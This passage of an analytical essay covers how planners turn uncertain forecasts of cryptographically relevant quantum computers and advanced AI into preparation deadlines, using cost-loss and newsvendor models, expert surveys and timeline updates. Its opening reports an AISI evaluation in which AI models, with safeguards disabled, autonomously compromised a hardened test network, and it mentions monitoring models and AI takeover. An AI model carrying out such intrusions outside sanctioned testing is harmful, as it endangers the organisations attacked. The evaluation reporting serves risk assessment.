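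AISI spent five months building a test network called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers, and its builders did not plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to recover a stored form of the research section's administrator password. They received no hints, so they formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools.

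| Model | Released in 2026 | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The result surprised even AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and that progress still exceeded them.

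The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was disabled. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would still have to get inside and then avoid or outpace any security team. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a particular company would survive an attack.

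A defender who treated the April result as a sign to start work had five months before the release of a model that could beat the harder network, and eight months before AISI reported that result. Criminals may take longer to get an equally capable model without safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put such models 6 to 10 months behind the leaders in 2025 and found narrower gaps more recently, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability.

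Haigh tells organisations to install fixes on exposed systems within hours instead of days, to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to replace or disconnect old exposed systems they can't update or monitor. A company can disconnect a system quickly, but replacing one the business depends on could easily take longer than the gap between the release of a new model and of its downloadable equivalent, so that work has to start before the warning sign appears.

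### Slowing the threat

When the warning time is too short, developers can try to lengthen it by slowing progress. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If every developer complied, the more dangerous models would come only after the preparations were complete, however long those took.

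OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The company said it lost ground to competitors as a result, and this is its main argument for common rules.

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures meaning better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports his argument that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that those advances could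 outpace work on monitoring.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be a poor warning sign on its own. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and leaves out gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If a developer taught a model to reason better in steps, the model could become a much better hacker while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

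Like the factoring records, perplexity could then barely change while the danger grew. The other tests might detect that danger. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

Diario TI reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he called for a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. That delay would guarantee some warning, but only enough for preparations that take two or three months.

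### Dates for slow work and signs for costly steps

Most preparations have several steps, and a planner can start some on a set date and others after a warning sign. Cheap steps should start on a set date because doing them early wastes little. Slow steps should too, because a warning sign is unlikely to come early enough to leave time for them. A planner can leave costly steps until a sign appears if they are quick.

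Suppose the 100-unit defence is a four-year migration. Planning, testing and ordering equipment take the first three years and cost 30 units, and the switch takes the final year and costs 70. If the planner finishes the first three years' work by a set date and switches only after a warning sign, the sign has to come one year before the threat instead of four. With a 40% chance that the threat ever arrives, the average cost is 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 units, plus 400 times the chance that the sign comes too late. This is cheaper than doing everything now if that chance is below 10.5%, and cheaper than waiting to do anything if the early work cuts the chance of being late by more than 4.5 percentage points.

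In cryptography, organisations can set fixed dates for listing their vulnerable systems and replacing hardware that they cannot update. New methods of key exchange also need a fixed date, because switching after a warning sign can't protect data that attackers have already recorded. It is better to wait for a sign before locking out cryptocurrency users who haven't moved to new keys, because doing so causes serious harm if the threat never comes. AI developers can likewise build monitoring tools by a fixed date and pause training when a model reaches an agreed level of ability.

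The planner has to choose the sign in advance, or people will argue about whether each new result counts. An organisation that says it is monitoring quantum computers should write down which result would make it act, and check that it could finish the remaining work in the time it expects to have after that result appears.

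## How the costs of being early and late fix the deadline

Every rule for turning a forecast into a deadline depends on an assumption about the costs of being early and late. Planners rarely write these costs down. When they do, they can calculate the best deadline. Each of the two simple rules, the most likely date and the threshold date, is correct for some set of costs.

### Naming the exact year

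Suppose the only goal is to name the year in which the threat arrives, and missing by one year is as bad as missing by twenty. The best answer is then the most probable year, because naming it minimizes the chance of being wrong. In the invented forecast, that year is 2033.

Under the exact-year assumption, preparing for the wrong year is an equal failure whether the preparation is early or late. This is true of a sweepstake, and of a planner who can buy only a single year's protection and should buy it for 2033. Most preparations last longer than that. If an organisation replaces its encryption by 2031, the new encryption still protects it in 2033, so finishing two years early wastes some money, while finishing two years late leaves the organisation exposed.

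### A price for each year

A more realistic model assigns a cost to each year of being early or late. Let *a* be the cost of each year of early readiness, such as upkeep and interest on the money spent. Let *b* be the cost of each year of exposure, when the threat has arrived but the protection is not ready. To find the best deadline, the planner checks whether being ready by the start of year *t* + 1 instead of year *t* would lower the expected cost. For simplicity, an arrival at any time in a year counts as coming at the start of that year.

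1. If the threat arrives by the end of year *t*, the delay adds a year of exposure and costs *b*. The chance of this is the cumulative probability, *F*(*t*).
2. If the threat has not arrived by then, the delay avoids a year of unneeded readiness and saves *a*. The chance of this is 1 − *F*(*t*).
3. On average, the delay pays if *a* × (1 − *F*(*t*)) is greater than *b* × *F*(*t*).
4. Adding *a* × *F*(*t*) to both sides gives *a* > (*a* + *b*) × *F*(*t*), so the delay pays if *F*(*t*) is less than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

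Cumulative probability never falls, so moving the deadline later lowers the expected cost only until that probability reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). If being a year early (*a*) costs the same as being a year late (*b*), the ratio is one half and the best deadline is the median date. If being a year late costs 19 times as much, the ratio is 1/20, or 5%, and the best deadline for the invented forecast is the start of 2030. The table shows why, with *a* at $1 million and *b* at $19 million.

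| Delay | Expected saving | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of 2027 to 2028 | $0.995 million | $0.095 million |
| From the start of 2028 to 2029 | $0.985 million | $0.285 million |
| From the start of 2029 to 2030 | $0.965 million | $0.665 million |
| From the start of 2030 to 2031 | $0.925 million | $1.425 million |

This is threshold planning with the threshold calculated from the costs. It also covers threats that may never arrive. For example, the flat forecast gives a 2% chance of arrival in each year from 2027 to 2046 and a 60% chance of "never". If *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold is 50%, which the cumulative probability never reaches, so the planner is right not to prepare. If *b* is nine times *a*, the threshold is 10%, and the planner should be ready by the start of 2032 at the latest.

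### The newspaper seller

Economists know this result from the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless the next day, and each customer who finds none left is a lost sale.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak derived the answer in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), as part of a general theory of stocks that they thought could extend to reserves of manpower and stand-by equipment. In the simplest version, each extra unit costs the same to buy and store, and each unit of unmet demand costs the same in lost revenue and other damage. The seller should add stock until the chance of running out equals the first cost divided by the second. If a unit costs $1 and a one-unit shortage costs $20, that chance is 5%. An unneeded unit wastes $1 and a needed one gains $19 after its own cost, so *a* is 1 and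 *b* is 19, as in the table. An extra unit of stock corresponds to an extra year of readiness, and running out to finishing late.

### One loss for any lateness

For some threats, the length of the exposure hardly matters. A thief who forges one signature may empty an account on the first day. If an AI system has already taken control, finishing the safety work six months later may not help. Let *L* now be the loss from being late at all, in money, and *k* the saving from each year of delay. The planner again compares readiness by the start of year *t* with readiness a year later:

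- If the threat arrives before year *t*, the planner is too late on either plan.
- If it arrives after year *t*, the planner is in time on either plan.
- If it arrives during year *t*, the delay turns success into failure and costs *L*.

The delay therefore saves *k* but adds an expected loss of *L* times the probability that the threat arrives in that one year. Delaying is worthwhile as long as that probability is below *k*/*L*. The cumulative probability doesn't affect the decision, because the loss from an arrival in an earlier year is the same whether or not the planner delays again.

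Suppose protection costs $30 million a year to maintain and being late would cost $1 billion, a ratio of 3%. The yearly probability is 0.5% in 2027, 1% in 2028 and 2% in 2029, so waiting is cheaper in each of those years. In 2030 it is 4%, so the planner should be ready before 2030 begins. If upkeep costs $100 million, the ratio is 10%, and the yearly probability never reaches it. On this model the planner should not prepare at all, although the threat has a better than even chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

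If the forecast has one peak and *k* is constant, the best deadline is never later than the most likely year. At the best deadline, the last year of delay must have been worthwhile and another year must not be. The yearly probability must therefore be no higher than *k*/*L* just before the deadline and no lower than *k*/*L* just after it, which can happen only where the forecast is rising or level. Past the peak, each year of delay is less risky than the one before, so a planner with good reason to wait one more year will have a better reason the next year and will never prepare.

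The year-by-year test can miss the choice of never preparing, so the planner has to check that separately. Suppose the system that needs protection will go out of service at the end of 2036:

| Yearly upkeep | Best deadline from the yearly test | Upkeep plus expected loss | Expected loss without preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Start of 2030 | $245 million | $515 million |
| $80 million | Start of 2032 or 2033 | $535 million | $515 million |
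| $100 million | None | | $515 million |

In the middle row, the threat has a 9% chance of arriving in 2033, which is above the 8% ratio. Protection that year is worth slightly more than it costs, but the planner would have to keep paying for it through 2035 and 2036, when the risk no longer justifies the upkeep.

If the forecast is flat, with a 2% chance every year, a cost ratio of 3% means never preparing and a ratio of 1% means preparing immediately. No ratio makes a date in between the single best one, so a cumulative threshold of 10% would be unjustified here.

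### Covering crops against frost

Weather forecasting has a version of the *k*/*L* rule called the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and Economic Value* (Richardson) traces to a 1922 paper by Ångström. A grower can pay a cost *C* to protect a crop tonight or risk a loss *L* if there is a frost. The grower should protect the crop whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*, as Carter explains in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972), following Thompson and Brier's 1955 paper. If covering the crop costs $100 and the crop is worth $2,000, the grower should cover it whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

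The grower decides each night separately and can take the covers off in the morning. If a planner could switch protection on and off each year, the $80 million of upkeep would be worth paying only in 2033. But an organisation that has replaced its cryptography cannot sensibly go back to the old kind each January, so the planner has to consider all the later years too.

Carter also examined what happens when forecasters name the most likely weather without giving its probability. A grower who covers the crop only when forecasters predict frost acts as if protection cost half as much as the loss. If covers cost a twentieth of the crop's value, that grower would still leave the crop uncovered on a night with a 40% chance of frost. Someone who prepares only for threats that are more likely than not makes the same mistake.

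But constant caution can be expensive as well. Carter compared several ways of using five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, from September 1965 to March 1966, using estimated costs for aircraft taking off and landing:

| Way of using the forecast | Average expense, as a share of the loss that protection could prevent |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the weather | 7.8% |
| Choosing the lowest expected cost from the probabilities | 10.3% |
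| Preparing for the most likely category | 10.9% |
| Preparing for one category better than forecast | 11.2% |
| Preparing for one category worse than forecast | 13.2% |

Caution did badly because preparing for the worst weather and getting clear skies cost three-quarters as much as preparing for clear skies and getting the worst. With costs that close, the most likely category was a fairly good guide.

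The cost-loss model also assumes that a false alarm doesn't change how people respond to the next one. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* applies the model to the villagers in the fable, who incur the cost *C* whenever they run to the hillside. If each false alarm makes them less willing to respond, its total cost is more than *C*, so it can be better to sound the alarm only when the probability of a wolf is above *C*/*L*. A central agency whose deadlines others can ignore may therefore need a higher threshold than an organisation planning only for itself.

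### What a 1% or 10% threshold implies

A planner can also use the formulas in reverse to check whether a chosen threshold fits the costs. Under the *a*/(*a* + *b*) rule, a 10% threshold implies that a year of exposure costs 9 times as much as a year of early readiness. Valsorda's 1%, if taken as a threshold, implies that it costs 99 times as much.

The planner can ask the same question about any date. Each whole-year deadline is best for a range of cost ratios on either side of the exact threshold. The last column again assumes that the system goes out of service at the end of 2036.

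| Ready by the start of | Date in the forecast | Cost of a year late ÷ cost of a year early | Fixed loss ÷ saving from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% date | 66 to 199 | 100 to 200 |
| 2030 | 5% date | 12 to 28 | 25 to 50 |
| 2031 | 10% date | 6.4 to 12 | 17 to 25 |
| 2033 | Most likely year | 2.3 to 3.7 | Never best |
| 2036 | Median | 0.9 to 1.2 | Never best |

Planning for the most likely year, 2033, is therefore reasonable on this forecast if being a year late is about three times as bad as being a year early. Few people would say that a successful attack on their encryption, or an AI takeover, is only three times as bad as finishing the defences too soon. The ratio of three depends on the shape of this forecast, and another forecast that also peaks in 2033 could give a very different ratio.

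Arrow and his co-authors recommended a similar check. Some earlier writers had set stock levels by choosing an acceptable chance of running out, without mentioning costs. Arrow and his co-authors noted that this choice depends on an unstated judgement about how much damage running out would do. They preferred to state the damage, but because people can estimate it only roughly, they suggested converting the estimate back into a probability to see whether it looked sensible. If demand follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution and the penalty for running out is fixed, a penalty of 100 times the cost of a unit corresponds to a 0.3% chance of running out, and a penalty of ten times the cost corresponds to a 5% chance.

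Those figures hold when one unit of stock equals one standard deviation of demand, a measure of its spread. For a bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of five years, the unit becomes five years of delay. Accepting a 10% chance of being late then implies that lateness causes a fixed loss of about 6 times what five years' delay would save, and accepting a 1% chance implies about 37 times. A loss about six and a half times as large therefore justifies a threshold ten times as strict.

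Different mixtures of costs can also lead to the same chance of falling short. In the inventory model, a 0.1% chance of running out could result from a fixed penalty of 228 times the unit cost, a penalty of 740 times the unit cost for each missing unit, or many combinations of the two. Someone who infers an organisation's costs from its deadline has to know whether it fears a fixed loss, a loss that grows with the shortfall, or both.

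### Very large losses

As *L* grows, *k*/*L* shrinks towards zero. With upkeep at $30 million, any loss above $6 billion sets the same deadline on the invented forecast, the start of 2027, whether the threat would ruin a company or a country. The formula can also make unlikely dangers look urgent. A one-in-a-million chance of arrival this year would justify $30 million of protection if the loss were more than $30 trillion, which is less than a year's world output.

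Richardson points out that the cost-loss model requires users to express the consequences as numbers and to care only about their average expense over the long run. An airport makes thousands of weather decisions, so its good and bad luck tend to balance, but a company that would go bankrupt after one loss can't rely on the long-run average. Carter proposed that users with limited capital read the forecast cautiously and protect more often than the simple ratio implies. For a threat that could end a civilisation, this caution lowers the thresholds even faster.

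One way to limit the problem is to measure the costs of preparing in the same terms as the threat. If two catastrophes are equally bad, and finishing the defence against the first a year earlier takes staff away from the second and makes the second half a percentage point more likely, then *k*/*L* is 0.5% however large *L* is. A planner can no longer claim that the stakes outweigh every cost, because the cost is a higher chance of an equally bad catastrophe. The half-point estimate may still be very poor.

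Once the risk threshold is so strict that even starting immediately would miss the deadline, a larger loss no longer changes the start date, but it can still justify spending more to finish sooner.

### Several threats under one budget

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies how a society should choose which of several disasters to prevent when the defences are expensive enough to affect its overall standard of living. It measures the benefit of a defence by the largest share of consumption people would give up for it, which can never exceed 100%, however large the loss.

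In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption unless society averts it. People would give up 40% of consumption, now and at that date, to avert one of them. They would give up 60% rather than 80% to avert both, because each further sacrifice hurts more when people have less left. If each defence costs 35% of consumption, either one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. But after paying for the first, people would give up only 33% of what remains for the second, so society should avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

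Averting threats in order, starting with the worst, can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three threats. Averting the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting either of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. The best choice is to avert the two smaller threats and leave the first, even though society should choose the first if it could afford only one defence, and averting all three would be better than averting the first alone.

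Many small threats can use up a budget in the same way. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, a society with moderate risk aversion should avert only 17 of them, however many there are. A society with risk aversion twice as high on the economists' scale should avert only 6.

Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real dangers, using numbers they call rough. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert a deadly pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With higher risk aversion, it should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. If the worst outcomes are too likely, expected welfare has no finite value in the model, so Martin and Pindyck exclude such cases by assumption.

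Their model assumes that each catastrophe is equally likely in every year, so it helps planners choose which threats to prepare for but not when to finish. Other threats that share the budget can also delay a defence, because they raise the value of each dollar. If a planner faces the fixed loss of $1 billion, and $30 million of upkeep displaces $45 million of benefits elsewhere, the ratio rises from 3% to 4.5%. The best deadline then moves from the start of 2030 to the start of 2031, even though the threat is no less likely or harmful.

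### Partial protection and rushed work

The formulas treat preparation as a single job that protects nothing until it is finished, but many jobs can be divided. Suppose that a tenth of an organisation's systems account for half of the $1 billion loss and a tenth of the $30 million upkeep. Their ratio of upkeep to loss is 3/500, or 0.6%, so they should be ready by the start of 2028. The ratio for the remaining systems is 27/500, or 5.4%, so their deadline is the start of 2031. Replacing a single deadline of 2030 with these two reduces the sum of upkeep and expected loss from $245 million to $229 million.

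When losses are large, halving a danger's frequency is also worth more than half as much as removing the danger entirely. Under Martin and Pindyck's formula with moderate risk aversion, a society that would give up 40% of its consumption to remove a danger would give up 25% to halve its frequency.

The cost of rushing, by contrast, favors a later deadline. Suppose a migration that begins at the start of 2027 takes four years at a normal pace. Finishing one year sooner costs an extra $40 million, and finishing another year sooner costs a further $120 million. Delaying readiness from the start of 2030 to the start of 2031 then saves $40 million in rush costs and $30 million in upkeep, but adds an expected loss of $40 million. The delay saves a net $30 million, so the normal pace is best. Being ready by the start of 2030 would be worthwhile only if the rush cost less than $10 million.

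Costs can also fall when a better method becomes available. Suppose one arrives in time for an organisation to finish by the start of 2034, after the peak of the forecast. Compared with being ready in 2030, waiting would add $270 million in expected losses and save $120 million in upkeep, so 2034 is the better deadline if the new method saves more than the remaining $150 million. The rule that the deadline should be no later than the most likely year therefore holds only while *k* is constant.

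### Learning while waiting

Economists who study irreversible investment add another reason for delay, known as option value. A planner who builds a defence can't recover the money if the threat turns out to be imaginary. Building now therefore has to be better than both doing nothing and waiting for more information.

Suppose a defence costs $100 million, and a threat with a 20% chance of arriving would cause a $1 billion loss if it arrived before the defence was built. Doing nothing costs $200 million on average, so building looks worthwhile. Now suppose an experiment will show within a year whether the threat is coming, the defence takes almost no time to build, and the chance of arrival during that year is 2%. Waiting for the result then costs $38 million on average (2% of $1 billion plus 18% of $100 million). Waiting is cheaper than building at once unless the chance of arrival during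 the year is above about 9%.

In the *k*/*L* rule, the value of what the planner will learn in a year adds to *k*. Real experiments seldom answer a question so clearly, and a catastrophe is also irreversible, so the case for waiting weakens as the loss grows. It weakens further when the defence takes years to build.

Even without an experiment, a planner learns each year whether the threat has arrived. This can overturn the advice never to prepare when upkeep costs $100 million, because that advice counted avoided upkeep as a saving even after the loss had happened. If the loss would destroy whatever the planner was protecting, nobody would pay for upkeep afterwards, so delay saves money only until the threat arrives. In that case, the planner should compare *k*/*L* with the probability that the threat arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet. At the start of 2033 this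 probability is about 11.5%, which is above the 10% ratio, so the planner should be ready by then. With a four-year lead time, the work has to begin at the start of 2029, before the planner can know whether the threat will arrive before 2033.

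## How well the early probabilities can be known

A frost forecaster can check a 5% chance against thousands of past nights. Nobody has built a CRQC, or an AI that outperforms every human expert, so forecasters of those threats have no past arrivals to count. They rely on expert opinion and trends, but these are least informative about the early tail of a forecast, the small chance that the threat arrives well before most people expect. An early arrival usually requires a break from the trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would involve a fairly large breakthrough. Past data can't show how likely such a breakthrough is.

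### Twenty-six quantum experts

The best-known quantum forecast is an annual survey for the Global Risk Institute. It defines a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) as a machine that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts' estimates of the chance of a CRQC averaged 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15.

The range of 28–49% is not a margin of error. Each expert picks a band of probabilities, and the pessimistic average uses the bottom of every band while the optimistic average uses the top. An expert who picks the middle band counts as 30% in one average and 70% in the other. Ivezic, the PostQuantum consultant, gives figures for the spread in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a critical review with the same title as the survey. They imply these totals:

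| Chance of a CRQC within ten years | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 7 |
| Above 5%, up to 30% | 6 |
| 30% to 70% | 7 |
| Above 70% | 6 |

More than a quarter of the experts think the ten-year risk is at most 5%, and almost as many think it is above 70%. The average does not show this disagreement, and more precise arithmetic cannot resolve it.

The optimistic ten-year average was 31% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives a pessimistic average of about 19% for 2024. The ten-year window moves forward each year, so these figures would rise slightly even if nobody changed their mind, but not by the 15 points that the optimistic average rose between 2024 and 2025.

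Ivezic also doubts the jump because the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26, so two or three people changing bands could noticeably alter the averages. But one expert moving up to the middle band adds only about 1.5 points to the optimistic average, so it would take about ten such moves to produce the whole jump. A change in who answered could explain more of the jump.

Over a longer period, expert opinion has both fallen and risen. In the 2019 survey, half the experts thought a cryptographically relevant quantum computer likely or highly likely by 2035. In 2025, only six of 26 gave it a more than 70% chance by about the same date, although the average estimate had been rising again for two years. Mosca and Piani attribute a dip in 2022 and 2023 to tighter venture capital and paused research after the pandemic.

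### From a ten-year figure to a 10% date

A planner who wants the 10% date needs to know how the risk builds up within the ten years. Suppose the ten years begin at the start of 2026. The yearly probability might stay constant, or it might start near zero and rise steadily, so that the cumulative probability grows with the square of the elapsed time.

| Survey average | 10% date if the yearly probability is constant | 10% date if it rises steadily |
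|---|---|---|
| 28% (pessimistic) | Mid-2029 | End of 2031 |
| 49% (optimistic) | Early 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Switching from 28% to 49% brings the 10% date forward by about a year and a half. Changing the assumed shape of the distribution moves it by about two and a half years, although people argue far more about the headline figure.

The 2024 survey's optimistic average was 14% for five years and 34% for ten, which suggests a shape between the two patterns and closer to the constant one. If the 2025 answers followed the same curve, the 10% date would fall in late 2028 on the optimistic reading and mid-2030 on the pessimistic one. But the five-year figure is probably too high, because it uses the top of each band, so an answer of "1% to 5%" counts as 5%.

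The 1% date falls in 2026 or 2027 under all four combinations. It is the least certain of the dates relative to the time remaining, but an organisation with a four-year migration doesn't need a more exact date because it would miss the deadline in either year.

### Forecasting from trends

In 2020 Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel used hardware data instead of opinion to forecast when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048. For machines built between 2003 and 2020, they combined the number of qubits and the error rate into a single index, which would have to reach about 4,100. They assumed that both measures would keep improving exponentially and fitted the trend to many random resamples of the data. Fewer than 5% of the fitted trends reached 4,100 before 2039.

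That 5% accounts for noise in the old data but not for the chance that the trend itself would change. When a reader questioned the figure, Sevilla estimated an upper limit for the real probability. He allowed a 5% chance that the model was wrong in the dangerous direction and added 5% of the remaining 95%, which gives almost 10% by 2040. About half of that estimate comes from the round number he chose for the chance that the model was wrong.

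The 2025 experts put the chance by about the same date five to seven times as high. One reason is that better methods have reduced the number of qubits an attack needs. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed in 2025 that 1,730 logical (error-corrected) qubits could be enough for an attack on RSA-2048.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had warned in slides from 2023 that ignoring advances in algorithms was a common mistake (Bernstein, 2026). He gave a 50% chance that a secret machine would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. Nobody can check either estimate yet, and the first may remain unchecked long after 2029 because the machine would be secret. In the 2025 survey, a majority of the 22 experts who answered a question about secrecy thought that covert research could change the timeline by two years or more.

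Ivezic would rather track measurable progress, such as the number of logical qubits and how many operations they can perform, than poll experts once a year. Measurements go out of date more slowly, but turning them into a date still requires a guess about growth. The Quantum Threat Tracker, a forecasting tool from Cambridge Consultants and the University of Edinburgh, shows how much the date depends on that guess. With its default settings, it forecasts that RSA-2048 will last until 2051. *Quantum Threat Tracker (QTT) Review Praising the Tool Questioning the Demo* objects that those settings assume slow hardware growth and heavy error correction. The reviewer suspects that newer inputs would give the early 2030s, but did not run the tool with them. The reviewer had seen the 2051 chart in a board-level briefing at a very large company.

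### The shrinking machine

Researchers have repeatedly cut their estimates of how large a CRQC must be:

| Year | Target | Physical qubits | Run time or main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours, with about one error per 1,000 operations |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026, Pinnacle | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Newer error-correcting codes and aggressive assumptions |
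| 2026, Google | 256-bit elliptic curves | About 500,000 | A more efficient circuit |
| 2026, Oratomic | 256-bit elliptic curves | About 10,000 | Qubits made from neutral atoms |

The fall from 20 million qubits to 1 million overstates the improvement, because the smaller machine may take about 20 times as long. Twenty million qubits running for 8 hours make 160 million qubit-hours, and one million running for a week make 168 million. The slower machine still threatens high-value keys, because an attacker would be willing to wait a week to break one. Oratomic's figure involves a similar tradeoff between qubits and time, because neutral atoms carry out operations slowly.

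A simple model shows what such a cut does to a forecast. Suppose today's best machine has 1,000 usable qubits and nobody knows how fast that number will double. The median guess is every two years, with a 10% chance that it doubles every year or faster. If the guesses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances of reaching the required size are:

| Within | 20 million qubits needed | 1 million qubits needed |
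|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.6% | 10% |
| 20 years | 25% | 50% |
| 30 years | 54% | 78% |

The early probability roughly quadruples, while the 30-year probability rises by less than half. This is because only very fast growth could have produced the larger machine in ten years, whereas even slow growth had a fair chance of producing it in 30. Discoveries of this kind therefore cause the largest proportional changes in the early probabilities, which are the figures threshold planners use.

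In the same model, the 10% date moves from about 14 years away to 10, and the median from about 29 years away to 20. The early date moves less because hardware grows fast in the scenarios that produce it, so it covers the missing distance in fewer years. A planner will get a more stable answer by estimating when the risk reaches 10% than by estimating the risk by 2035.

### AI forecasts in 2026

AI forecasts changed even faster. In November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a report based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project rewrote its forecasts within days.

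Other forecasters also moved. Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil still expected a much longer wait. These forecasts concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
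| AI Futures Project | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used several methods to date the first event. The earliest date, February 2027, came from fitting their own model to METR's estimate, and the latest, mid-2028, came from extending a trend in how much faster staff said AI made them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods depend on data from one company, Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report because, co-founder Sam McCandlish said, it could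 help competitors. Zvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and thinks any plan should still work if it takes longer.

The group already had reason to be wary of agreement between methods. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when coding would be automated in three ways, using coding speed-ups, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. At that time, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report.

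### How far the dates moved

The forecasts had been moving in both directions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. For AI at the level of top experts, two members' dates compare as follows:

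| Forecast | 10% date | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | 2028 or earlier | 2035 |
| Both, November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | Near 2028 |

(Lifland's 2028 is his 10% date for superintelligence, which should come no sooner than top-expert AI. The November dates follow from the group's 35–65% range.)

Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years and Lifland's by about seven, while their 10% dates probably moved by only a year or so because they were already close to the present. The 10% date has always been too soon for anyone whose preparations take five years.

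Probabilities for a fixed year were much less steady. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog noticed in August that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Three months later, the group's range for the same deadline was 35–65%.

### Small odds that came up

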